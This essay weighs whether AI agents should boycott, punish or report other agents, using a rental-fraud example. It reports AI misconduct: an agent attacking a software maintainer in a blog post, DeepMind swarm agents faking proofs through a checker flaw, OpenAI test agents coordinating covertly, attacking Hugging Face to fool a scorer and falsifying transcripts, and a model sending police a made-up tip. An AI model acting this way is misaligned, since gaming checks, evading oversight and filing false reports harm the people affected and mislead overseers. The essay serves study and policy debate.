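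An operator then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. Nobody has verified this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His evidence for the first possibility includes activity logs, which show that the agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. So a person is probably behind the agent, but Shambaugh still has no named person to hold responsible.

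### What the owner asked for

The operator's statement also raises the objection that an agent has no mandate to punish people if its owner never asked it to. He says he set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software. Read narrowly, that job didn't include attacking a maintainer. But he also told the agent to blog about its work, and when it reported comments on its code, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He can hardly be surprised that an agent would read such loose instructions broadly.

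In the rental market, an agent that punishes a firm can cost its own owner money even if nobody levies a fine. Suppose a tenant's agent is boycotting a blacklisted firm, and the firm has one real flat that suits the tenant and costs $100 a month less than the next best. If the agent refuses the flat to keep up the boycott, the tenant pays an extra $1,200 a year. The benefit, if there is one, goes to other tenants. A false warning could cost the tenant even more if the firm sues for defamation.

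Supporters can answer that an owner may give permission in advance. Some tenants would pay a little more to avoid a firm that cheats others, as some shoppers boycott companies they disapprove of. Clear permission answers the objection for refusals, truthful warnings, reports and joining a boycott. It also narrows the accountability gap, since the owner can be asked about the decision. It does not justify unauthorized fines or sabotage, because a tenant cannot authorize an agent to do what the tenant has no right to do.

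### Informal punishment among people

Critics who call every boycott vigilantism have to explain why people may boycott businesses at all. Radzik, Bennett and colleagues note in *The Ethics of Social Punishment* that John Stuart Mill is one of the few philosophers to discuss informal punishment at any length. In *On Liberty*, he says that we may avoid people we think badly of and caution others against them. He distinguishes what they suffer as a natural consequence of their faults from penalties that others inflict in order to punish them. By that test, a tenant's agent may refuse to deal with a firm and warn others about it, even if the firm loses heavily. But Mill was writing about faults that mainly harm the person who has them, and he allowed harsher treatment of people who injure others, so his distinction does not condemn a boycott of a fraudulent firm.

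Linda Radzik, whose lectures form the core of the book, defends some boycotts and public shaming as legitimate social punishment. She thinks its proper aim is to put moral pressure on wrongdoers to make amends. Whether it is permissible depends on what the wrongdoer deserves, what good the punishment does and whether the punisher has the authority to punish. A boycott that ended when the firm repaid its victims could meet her aim, but a permanent and secret blocklist could not, because a firm cannot make amends if it doesn't know what it is accused of. The authority condition is harder for an AI agent to meet, because Radzik is writing about ordinary people enforcing moral norms. An agent would probably have to get its authority from an owner who had chosen to take part.

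Paul Billingham and Tom Parr also draw on Locke in *Online Public Shaming* (2020). They accept that shaming can support valuable social norms, but require it to be proportionate and accountable, and conclude that most online shaming fails to meet these conditions. Joint exclusion by agents would have trouble meeting them too. Together, these defenses support truthful warnings and a boycott that is public, limited and open to correction. They do not support sabotage or automatic exclusion with no route to readmission.

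Nozick's argument also places a demand on the critics. He argues that those who prohibit people from enforcing their own rights must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage, and that the cheapest way to do so is usually to protect them. Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, objects that compensation cannot make up for infringing someone's procedural rights. Even so, it is reasonable to demand protection in practice. If a platform forbids tenants' agents to share blocklists and then takes a month to read a complaint about a false listing, the tenants who lose their deposits in that month have a fair grievance against the platform.

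## The middle position: refuse and report, but do not punish

On the middle view, a tenant's agent that suspects fraud should decline the deal, tell a human who can look into it, and leave any penalty to a platform, regulator or court. Supporters think this keeps much of the protection peers can offer without the unauthorized punishment critics object to.

The best argument for this position is that refusing takes less evidence than punishing. Suppose a flat is worth $250 more to the tenant than the next best one, and the tenant's agent has to risk a $1,000 deposit to get it. Paying loses more than it gains on average once the chance of fraud exceeds 20%, since 0.2 × $1,000 equals 0.8 × $250. An agent that puts the chance at 25% should therefore refuse to pay. But if its estimates are accurate, three out of four firms that it suspects to this degree are honest, and fining them all would mostly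 punish the innocent. A report needs only enough evidence to be worth the recipient's time, because the recipient can look for more before acting.

### The fraudster's own agent

Peers would have less need to intervene if the letting firm's agent refused to advertise flats that do not exist. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws even when their owners tell them not to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owners and willing to break the law for them. They also propose that the law place duties on AI agents directly, without giving them legal rights.

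Having the firm's own agent refuse has large advantages over a boycott. The agent has seen its instructions, so it may know about the fraud before the first tenant writes in. It doesn't need to persuade other agents, and its refusal doesn't harm honest landlords.

The safeguard fails if the agent does not know what it is helping with, for example if it has only a list of addresses and an order to collect deposits. A determined fraudster can also choose a model without the safeguard, or train it out of a model whose weights are public. Tenants then depend on their own agents to notice that something is wrong. Designing those agents to follow the law does not determine what they should do after that, because an agent can obey every law without trying to enforce any.

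### What the developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both come close to the middle position. In the Model Spec dated December 18, 2025, OpenAI limits its models to goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec. It rules out "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" as a goal, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. It separately forbids its models to take illegal actions. A tenant's agent built on an OpenAI model should therefore refuse to help with a fraud, but should not adopt the goal of stopping other people's frauds.

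Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more sympathetic to whistleblowing in principle. Anthropic accepts that Claude might be justified in reporting severe human misconduct to an outside party without permission, after exhausting other options. For now, though, Anthropic wants Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option", because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Each of these reasons could change, so Anthropic's rule is provisional, unlike OpenAI's.

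The two companies also differ on how a model should treat other agents that do wrong. Anthropic tells Claude not to join in other agents' illicit behavior, and to report rogue behavior by any AI to the people Claude answers to, even if they haven't asked. OpenAI's Spec deals mainly with whether a model should obey other agents. It gives no authority to instructions that reach a model through its tools, as most messages from a stranger's agent would.

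Anthropic's reporting duty covers less of the rental case than it might seem to, because Anthropic uses "rogue" to mean an AI that acts in ways humans cannot correct or control. The letting firm's agent is under its owner's control, and the owner is directing the harm. Even so, neither company's rules stop a tenant's agent from telling the tenant that a listing looks fraudulent, which is part of its job. If the tenant then asks it to inform the platform, or gave it a standing instruction to report scams, the report is authorized and the objection to agents enforcing rules on their own initiative no longer applies.

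Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay that argues for AI reporting, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model. In those tests, Anthropic saw whistleblowing only where the model worked inside an organization that was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic still called this behavior unintended and advised customers against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might encounter apparent evidence of grave institutional wrongdoing.

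### Complaints and whistleblowing

Much of the worry about AI whistleblowing does not apply to a tenant's agent. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the business ethicist Peter Jubb's definition of a whistleblower as someone with privileged access to an organization's information who discloses wrongdoing in it to an outside body that could put it right. The paper stresses that such disclosure breaks a rule, because the whistleblower owes the organization secrecy. A tenant's agent owes the letting firm no secrecy and knows only what the firm told a prospective customer, so it is making an ordinary complaint when it reports a false listing to the platform. The firm's own agent would be a whistleblower if it made the same report.

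The tenant's agent has a duty of confidentiality to the tenant. A report that attached the whole conversation could reveal the tenant's income, current address and the most rent the tenant would pay, so the agent should send only what the recipient needs.

The case for letting agents blow the whistle is strongest inside AI companies, the focus of *AIs as Whistleblowers*. As AI systems take over research and development, employees may no longer understand the work well enough to notice misconduct, and those who do notice risk their jobs and reputations by speaking up. An AI system that already reads the code and messages could report what it comes across. In one of the essay's examples, an agent finds that an outside account can see unreleased models and traces the change to the employee who gave it the task, so raising the problem with that employee would tip off the culprit.

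The essay proposes wording for a company's internal rules, under which an agent weighs how likely and how severe the misconduct is, what context it may lack, and how much time an investigation would take from its main task. The agent should check before it reports. For example, an agent sees that someone has removed three cases from a safety test. It finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it does not file a report.

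This habit of checking would be useful in the rental market, since many suspicious listings have innocent explanations. The rest of the argument applies less well to rentals. An AI company can usually inspect and correct its own misbehaving agent without waiting for a whistleblower, as the essay acknowledges. Tenants and platforms cannot inspect a letting firm's agent this way, so reports from those who have dealt with it matter more. But a tenant's agent has much less information to check its suspicions against than an agent with access to a company's files.

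### Two hotlines for agents

In September 2026, two hotlines opened where AI agents can report each other, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, set up the AI Contact Hotline for agents in closed environments with very little internet access, especially those that see other agents coordinating to break rules. The AI Agent Hotline serves agents with full internet access. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* describes both as ways to alert human researchers, created after incidents in which agents noticed misconduct but did not always report it.

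The AI Agent Hotline also has a section for people, with a text that developers can copy into their agents' instructions, according to Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline*. Under this text, an agent must report at once if it finds credible evidence of unauthorized access, a security breach or the misuse of login details. This addresses the problem of authority, because the agent is then reporting on its developer's orders. An agent that finds the hotline by itself has no such permission, and in a closed test it may even break its developer's rules by contacting an outsider.

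Heute counted three reports from agents so far. Two were about an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third was about an incident that was not yet public. If the first two concerned the July attack on Hugging Face, they came far too late to stop it. Three reports are too few to show whether agents will use the lines or whether their reports are reliable.

It is also unclear how the recipients verify the reports. Greenblatt publishes cryptographic keys and warns agents not to trust the hotline if the keys do not match. The keys help an agent confirm that it has reached him, but they don't help him check whether the agent is telling the truth. He also can't easily tell whether a message came from an agent or a human. His profile asks humans not to use the line, but Diario Popular says that people can file reports on both lines.

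The AI Agent Hotline lets the sender mark a report as public. An unchecked public report works much like a public warning, and a firm could lose customers over it before any human has made a decision. A supporter of the middle position should want reports to stay private until somebody has checked them.

Neither hotline was built for consumer fraud. A tenant's agent with evidence of a false listing would do better to report it to the platform, which can take the listing down, or to the FTC.

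### A procedure for reports

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an agent should not send "freestyle-emails to some authority" whenever it suspects wrongdoing. They sketch a four-part institution to receive its reports.

1. **Monitoring.** The institution records who disclosed what, when, through which channel and with what evidence. It then works out which rules applied to the agent and whether the disclosure broke a duty of secrecy.
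2. **Authorized channels.** There are three levels: a company's internal compliance office, an independent auditor and a regulator. An agent starts with the compliance office unless the matter is urgent. If that office fails to act within set limits, the report can go higher.
3. **Screening.** The agent must have had privileged access to the information and must allege wrongdoing that is more than trivial. Its account must be coherent, and reliable evidence must not contradict it.
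4. **Protection against retaliation and abuse.** The institution replaces the agent's name with a pseudonym and keeps the real name in a vault that only designated investigators may open. It logs each time they do. It also limits who can see the disclosed material.

A report that passes the test leads to an investigation. If an agent breaks secrecy through a reporting channel and its report fails the test, the institution treats the report as an unauthorized disclosure and can sanction the agent. An agent that went straight to the regulator in a non-urgent case would therefore lose its protection, even if everything it said was true.

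Slavkovik and colleagues apply the procedure only to reports about the company that made or deployed the agent. They treat reports about users as a question of when to allow exceptions to confidentiality. They think reports about other agents are perhaps the hardest to justify, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another.

A rental platform would need to change the procedure's definitions before using them. The procedure protects a disclosure only if it breaks a duty of secrecy. A tenant's agent has no such duty to the letting firm, so its report would be neither protected nor punished. A platform could drop this condition and require firsthand experience instead of privileged access. The reporting levels would also change, with the agent telling the tenant first, then the platform, and then a regulator if the platform did nothing.

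The screening test should be easy to pass, and it is, if passing only opens an investigation. When a scammer copies an honest firm's listing, an accusation against either advertiser would pass because both are coherent and consistent with the duplicate listings. The platform would then have to compare identity documents and payment records, and let each advertiser respond, before it suspended anyone.

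In the rental market, the pseudonym would also hide the tenant's agent from a landlord who might retaliate, while investigators could still find an agent that kept sending false reports. But an accused firm sometimes needs to know which deal a complaint is about in order to answer it, and naming the deal may be enough to identify the tenant.

### Reports that nobody reads

Critics of the middle position say that a report protects no one if nobody acts on it. Agents' complaints went unread in an experiment at Google DeepMind, and during the attack on Hugging Face no agent reported the others. While a report waits for action, the letting firm keeps collecting deposits from tenants whose agents have noticed nothing.

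Agents can file reports faster than people can check them. Suppose a platform's staff can check 200 reports a day and agents send 1,000. After ten days the backlog is 8,000 reports, and a new one waits 40 days. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns of the same problem inside companies, where false alarms from AI systems could drown out the reports that matter.

Other reports may never reach the queue, because a complaint form that screens out software will also screen out honest agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails from self-described AI agents. One complained that websites' bot defenses treat agents that admit to being AIs the same as agents that hide it, and that there is "no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". Schneier found the emails only "vaguely coherent", but the problem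 exists whether or not the agent's account is reliable.

Supporters can reply that refusing works even if nobody reads the report, because the tenant still keeps the $1,000. That protects the tenant whose agent spotted the fraud, but it doesn't help the next tenant.

Protecting the next tenant depends on platforms handling reports better, which they can do. If the 1,000 daily reports concern only 150 listings, software can group them and staff can check every listing the same day. The platform can also hold deposits on a suspect listing while it investigates. An honest landlord then waits a few days for the money, which is a much smaller loss than exclusion. If complaints went to the next authority after a deadline, platforms could no longer ignore them without consequences.

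Better records would help the staff decide. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by the research organization GovAI, points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data. This leaves out sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history, that investigators may need to find out what went wrong. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving agents and keep detailed records of them. But the proposal concerns security failures, and would do little about a letting firm whose agent works as the firm intends.

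Reporting does not help where no authority will act. If no regulator can practically reach the firm and its platform earns fees from it, the middle position allows tenants' agents only to refuse. In that case, supporters of peer enforcement have the stronger argument, at least for truthful warnings. A moderate defender of the middle position could accept such warnings, as long as the agent giving them says what it saw and lets other agents decide for themselves.

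### Reports that do damage

A report can hurt its target as much as a sanction would. If a platform automatically suspends a firm after three complaints, agents that only file reports have in effect decided the case, and the firm loses its customers.

Agents can produce false reports without any malice. One agent running a simulated vending business tried to report an ordinary daily fee to the FBI as a crime. In a real case from July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). It sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description on one of those pages. The model was not trying to expose wrongdoing.

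The tip did no known damage, because the police website marked it as spam and nobody passed it to investigators. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing the incident "unacceptable". The case is awkward for the middle position because the filter that stopped this false tip might well have stopped a true one. Stricter screening protects more innocent people but leaves more genuine reports unread.

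Some people will lie. *AIs as Whistleblowers* mentions fabricated evidence and complaints meant to damage a colleague's career. A competing landlord could tell its agent to report every cheaper flat in the neighborhood.

One remedy is to charge for false complaints, as Ng and Shen did in their simulated market. With their filing fee of 1 point, award of 3 and penalty of 2, a victim whose chance of winning is p can expect to gain

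3p − 2(1 − p) − 1 = 5p − 3,

so a victim who cares only about points should complain only if p is above 60%. That would discourage guesswork. But a witness who has lost nothing receives no compensation, and can only lose points by filing. The same charge would silence a tenant's agent that spotted the fraud and kept its owner's deposit safe, although its report might save the next tenant's money. A platform could get around this by charging only for reports that the sender knew to be false, if it could tell which those were.

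The main reply is that a mistaken report can be corrected before it does harm, provided that the recipient actually decides whether to act on it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* recommends acting on AI reports as little as possible while their reliability is uncertain. Under this approach, complaints alone would never trigger a suspension on a rental platform, however many agents sent them. The platform would first look for its own evidence and hear from the firm. A peer boycott doesn't require anyone to check the accusation before it takes effect.

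Someone also has to answer for false reports. Slavkovik and colleagues note that European Union law protects people who report breaches of it, but ask whether it also protects people who have an AI agent report for them. They say the law also needs to settle who is liable when an agent wrongly discloses information. The Philadelphia case raises a similar question. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly give the police a false report, but Geo News points out that the statute refers to "a person".

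## Do agents police one another, and does it stop the harm?

Peer enforcement and the middle position both depend on agents noticing and acting on other agents' wrongdoing. The evidence on whether they do is recent, and most of it comes from studies of agents that cheated on a task or held back money from a common pool. Few studies involve an agent obeying a fraudulent owner. The difference matters because an operator whose agent cheats on a task usually wants to know and can stop it, while the letting firm in the rental example wants its agent to continue.

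### The DeepMind swarm

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that the team asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. A program checked each proof. The team instructed the agents that every proof had to be genuine and that any attempt to get around the check would earn no credit.

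The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the check. They could also send complaints through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organizers. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not set out to study cheating.

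In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the checking program that let fake proofs through. Its fakes went into the library with the other accepted proofs, and agents looking there for good techniques learned how to cheat. Within 27 minutes, agents had faked solutions to the remaining 34 problems.

Only 9% of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and another 5% refused at first but then gave in. Most, 62%, never noticed it and kept working on real proofs while the problems ran out. The remaining 24%, whom Paglieri and his colleagues call whistleblowers, refused to cheat and objected in some way. Among the agents that noticed the flaw, 63% objected.

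An agent called prover-beta audited the library, found that the new proofs were fake and told three other agents. It also filed complaints demanding that the organizers disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its research journal that it would prove nothing more until somebody restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test but declined to use it. It then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, suggested repairs to the checking program.

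Nobody had asked these agents to police the others, so the case is good evidence that agents will sometimes do it unprompted. But the whistleblowers had a stake in the outcome, because each problem closed for good once the program accepted a proof, and every fake took a problem away from the honest agents. By contrast, a tenant's agent that has already found its owner a flat loses nothing if the letting firm defrauds someone else. The whistleblowers were also defending a rule that their operators had written into their instructions. And prover-phi guessed that the organizers had planted the open problems as a test, which may have affected its behavior.

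An owner who chose this model could not have predicted whether his agent would report a fraud, ignore it or join in. tbreak, a technology website, reports that all 100 agents ran on the same trained model with the same core instructions, apart from a mathematical specialty assigned at random. The split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers also appeared in independent runs, according to The Next Web, so it was not a fluke.

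### Why the objections changed nothing

The objections did not save any of the 34 problems. Clark quotes the researchers' explanation that nobody monitored the complaints during the run and that the agents had no way to dispute a claim, remove a fake from the library or penalize a cheat.

The cheats were also fast, closing a problem every 48 seconds on average. If they had worked at a steady pace, a person who read a complaint and suspended submissions ten minutes after the discovery would have saved about 21 problems, and one who took half an hour would have saved none. Most of the agents were too slow as well, since 62% never noticed, even though the evidence was in a library they could all read.

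Prover-beta's boycott failed for another reason. The cheats needed nothing from prover-beta, and when it stopped work it left more problems for them. A boycott hurts its target only if the target needs something from the boycotters, as a letting firm needs tenants' deposits. The public warnings may have backfired too, since an agent that had not yet noticed the method could learn it from a post that named it.

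The agents that switched from honest work to cheating offer some support for peer enforcement. One decided that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff" after it saw other agents' fakes go through. Others switched after cheats repeatedly beat them to a problem with a fraction of the effort. Quick, visible penalties might have kept these agents honest, since they responded to what happened to other agents.

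Paglieri and his colleagues blame the setup, calling the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity" in a phrase quoted by tbreak. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and recommend graduated sanctions, a way to resolve conflicts and a say for the agents in making the rules. They argue that repairing the checking program would not be enough, because cheats would look for the next flaw. Cutting off communication would not be enough either, because agents used the same channels to spread the cheating and to expose it.

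These proposals are reasonable, but the experiment cannot show which of them would have stopped the cheating, because the agents had no power to punish and nobody was reading their complaints. A supporter of the middle position could argue that one attentive human would have been enough. If the agents had been able to delete proofs, the cheats might have deleted honest ones.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members. The case fits this warning, since nearly a quarter of the agents defended the rules but the group still filled its library with fakes.

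### Silence during the attack on Hugging Face

Two months earlier, a larger group of agents had seen more serious misconduct and done less about it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorized way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, who later set up one of the hotlines, worked on the investigation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

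An error in the test had made the tasks of many of these agents impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to press accounts, five or six agents considered raising the alarm, but none did. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but the attack went on without it.

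Six agents would be 0.5% of the 1,200, compared with 24% in the DeepMind swarm. The figures are not directly comparable. DeepMind's figure covers every agent in the experiment, including those not inclined to cheat. The 1,200 are only the agents that used the board, and many of them found it while looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's agents also ran on different models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

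The investigators could have missed something. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR itself calls often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data, and agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A few uncounted agents may have thought about reporting, but the investigators are unlikely to have overlooked widespread protest.

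The agents' incentives probably explain much of the difference. In the DeepMind swarm, one agent's cheating took problems away from the rest. In the OpenAI test, a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the others. Fehr and Gächter's players made a similar sacrifice when they gave up money to punish people who let the group down, but these agents did it to help the group cheat. They also warned one another, but only about information that they thought would get a newcomer disqualified. An agent that reported the board would also have exposed its own use of it.

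Tenants' agents are more like the honest mathematicians, because fraud costs their owners deposits. Agents that work for several fraudulent landlords would be more like the OpenAI group. They could share false references and ways around a platform's checks, and none of them would gain by reporting the rest. Peer policing is therefore most likely to come from agents whose owners are being defrauded, and those agents often have the least information about the fraud.

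Clark also describes how, in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mainly to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers who found the posts say that activity plummeted a day after OpenAI learned of them, probably because OpenAI intervened. An operator that wants misconduct to stop can evidently act faster than any boycott, and in the rental case the operator is the letting firm.

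### Warnings against organized fraud

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, come closer to the rental case because their cheating agents were ordered to defraud people. They simulated a social network of 110 agents, ten of which had instructions to deceive as many of the others as possible into transferring money. The other 100 stood in for ordinary users of different ages and personalities. The fraudsters started with posts based on 28 types of scam, including false investments, jobs and charities. They could then contact users privately, build trust and ask for payment.

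The fraudsters' own models provided almost no protection. Apart from Llama-3.1-405B, which often took no action, every model that Ren and colleagues tested in this role went along with the fraud nearly every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most cautious of these, refused in 0.3% of cases. These models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often, but the result shows why tenants cannot count on the letting firm's agent to refuse.

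The share of users who lost money depended heavily on the model behind the fraud. Fraudsters running on DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41% of users, compared with 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2% for some weaker models. The DeepSeek-R1 fraudsters succeeded partly by working together. When Ren and colleagues stopped them from sharing information in private, the share of users they defrauded fell to 17%. The fraudsters also commented in support of each other's posts, and 41% of their victims had dealt with at least two of them. A tenant's agent that seeks a second opinion about a landlord could therefore easily get it from the landlord's accomplice.

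Longer conversations also helped the fraudsters. About 11% of DeepSeek-R1's private conversations ended in a payment when the limit was five rounds, but 60% did when it was forty. A tenant's agent that suspects a scam therefore has a reason to break off early, since continuing the conversation to gather evidence for a report may put its owner's deposit at risk.

Ren and colleagues then tested whether users could protect each other. They told the users' agents to post warnings, message other users and share advice whenever they detected a fraud or fell for one. When every user's agent had these instructions, fraudsters running on DeepSeek-V3 defrauded 2% of users, down from 15%. The share of private conversations that ended in a payment fell from 46% to 12.5%. The benefit was almost as large when only half of the users' agents had them.

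The fall from 15% to 2% is probably too large to be chance. The paper reports 11%, 12% and 15% in different places for what appears to be the same setup without the extra instructions, so a change of a few percentage points would mean little, but 2% is well below that range.

Central enforcement did about as well. When a monitoring agent watched public activity and removed accounts it judged suspicious, the fraudsters' success rate fell to 3%. Warning labels were much less effective, reducing the rate to 10%, and the share of private conversations that ended in a payment rose slightly, from 46% to 50%. Ren and colleagues added the labels to public posts only halfway through each run, which may partly explain the difference.

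Users also defended themselves better when they had a stronger model. Replacing Qwen-2.5-32B with DeepSeek-V3 cut the share who lost money from 11% to 1%, without any special instructions to warn others. Tenants with capable agents may therefore need less peer policing, although giving the fraudsters a stronger model would push the rate back up.

This is the best experimental support for shared warnings, but it does not show that agents will give them unprompted. The users' agents could already tell each other about scams in the ordinary runs, and the fraudsters still reached 15%. The improvement came when the researchers told the agents to speak up, an instruction that an owner can also give. The warnings did not include fines or interference, so the result supports the milder responses on the ladder and leaves open whether punishment would add anything.

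### Fines among language models

Experiments with costly punishment are less encouraging. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had language models play public goods games in which they could pay to sanction one another. According to Ng and Shen, traditional language models sustained contribution rates of 69% to 94%, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed between 27% and 63%. These models explicitly reasoned their way toward free-riding, or benefiting from the common pool without contributing a fair share.

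If reasoning makes models better at spotting chances to free-ride, more capable agents may also leave punishment to others. The DeepMind whistleblowers ran on a much newer model and objected in large numbers, but this does not refute that possibility, because they gave up very little by posting a warning or filing a complaint.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models with people in a similar game. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token put in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 tokens and returned 1.6 to the group. In one version, players could then anonymously pay one token to take three from another player. A player who kept all 20 tokens gained 12 compared with contributing them all, and the other three could wipe out that gain by spending only 4 tokens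 between them.

Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any size, and final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment than without it. In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

Some models also punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, players who gave more to the pool received more punishment. Among people, this can be revenge by free-riders who have been punished, but the models showed almost no tendency to retaliate after a fine. Teo suggests that, from the first round, they reflexively picked out the most conspicuous contributor. That fits two of the three sizes, but the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round and only later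 showed the opposite pattern overall.

At 32 billion parameters the pattern reversed, and low contributors received more punishment. Teo treats the finding about who was punished as secondary because it reversed with model size and the results changed substantially with the wording of the instructions. The software also recorded answers it could not read as no punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded.

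The lack of any benefit was more consistent, and Teo's main result suggests why. Human players contribute less over the course of the game as they learn what others are doing. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and Teo found no sign that the models revised their expectations from round to round. A fine will not discourage an agent that does not learn from it. The agents in the DeepMind swarm did change their behavior after watching others, so Teo's result may not hold for current systems. The study is also a working draft that covers a single family of fairly small models.

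### Eight versions of one market

Ng and Shen's simulated market makes it possible to compare punishment with milder responses. They ran it for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. The 18 traders were told to maximize their own points and had no obligation to cooperate. Ng and Shen also added "trolls", simple programs that take other traders' goods without delivering their own. Four arrived after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, bringing trolls to 47% of the market. Under all eight sets of rules, traders could refuse deals, remember past partners and post warnings. Seven of the sets added another mechanism.

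| Mechanism added | Rounds 1–50 (no trolls) | Rounds 151–200 (16 trolls) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mediator carries out trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Traders can cut and form links | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Central regulator fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
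| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The figures are average points per honest trader. Paying to punish came last, with 43% fewer points than the version that added nothing. Ng and Shen say that traders left others to pay for punishment. That can be at most part of the explanation, because a market where nobody punishes should do about as well as one where nobody can. The gap was already 129 points per trader in the first 50 rounds, before any trolls arrived. That early gap must have come from punishment among the ordinary traders, trades that no longer took place, or chance differences between the two runs.

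Letting traders cut links is closer to exclusion, and it worked much better. Honest traders finished 12% ahead of those who could only refuse and warn. Their lead grew from 21 points in the first 50 rounds to 53 in the last 50, as the trolls multiplied. Ng and Shen also cite earlier work by Fu and colleagues, in which cooperation in public goods games rose from a rate of 0.19 to 0.85 when agents could cut ties to cheats. Agents in both studies also had information about reputation, so cutting ties may not explain all of the improvement. But in the market, public reputation scores were worse than nothing when traders could not change their links.

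Ng and Shen ran each version only once. In a second set of runs, they replaced the simple trolls with language-model agents told to sabotage the market. The first attempt at sabotage raised honest traders' points by 14%, and Ng and Shen think the saboteurs had accidentally brought in more trade. Because single results can mislead in this way, a 12% lead in one run is weak evidence for cutting links, though the 43% loss from paid punishment is harder to dismiss.

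Refusals and warnings did surprisingly well on their own. The version with no added mechanism outperformed four of the seven versions that had one, including the version with a complaint procedure, and honest traders stayed profitable even when trolls made up nearly half the market. Binding contracts mostly hindered trade. Traders completed 2,717 trades with them, compared with 12,563 when they had only messages and memory.

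The mediator won by making cheating impossible in any deal that both traders handed over to it, and its service was free. Honest traders' earnings dipped after each new group of trolls arrived but recovered within 10 to 20 rounds, as the traders learned to avoid the newcomers or send deals through the mediator. Even the strongest saboteurs, who combined bogus offers with insinuations about honest traders, reduced honest traders' points by only 13%.

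A rental platform could similarly hold each deposit until the tenant has the keys. This would protect tenants whose agents never noticed the fraud, and no agent would have to accuse or punish anyone. It would not help on a site that doesn't handle payments, or if the firm persuaded tenants to pay the firm directly.

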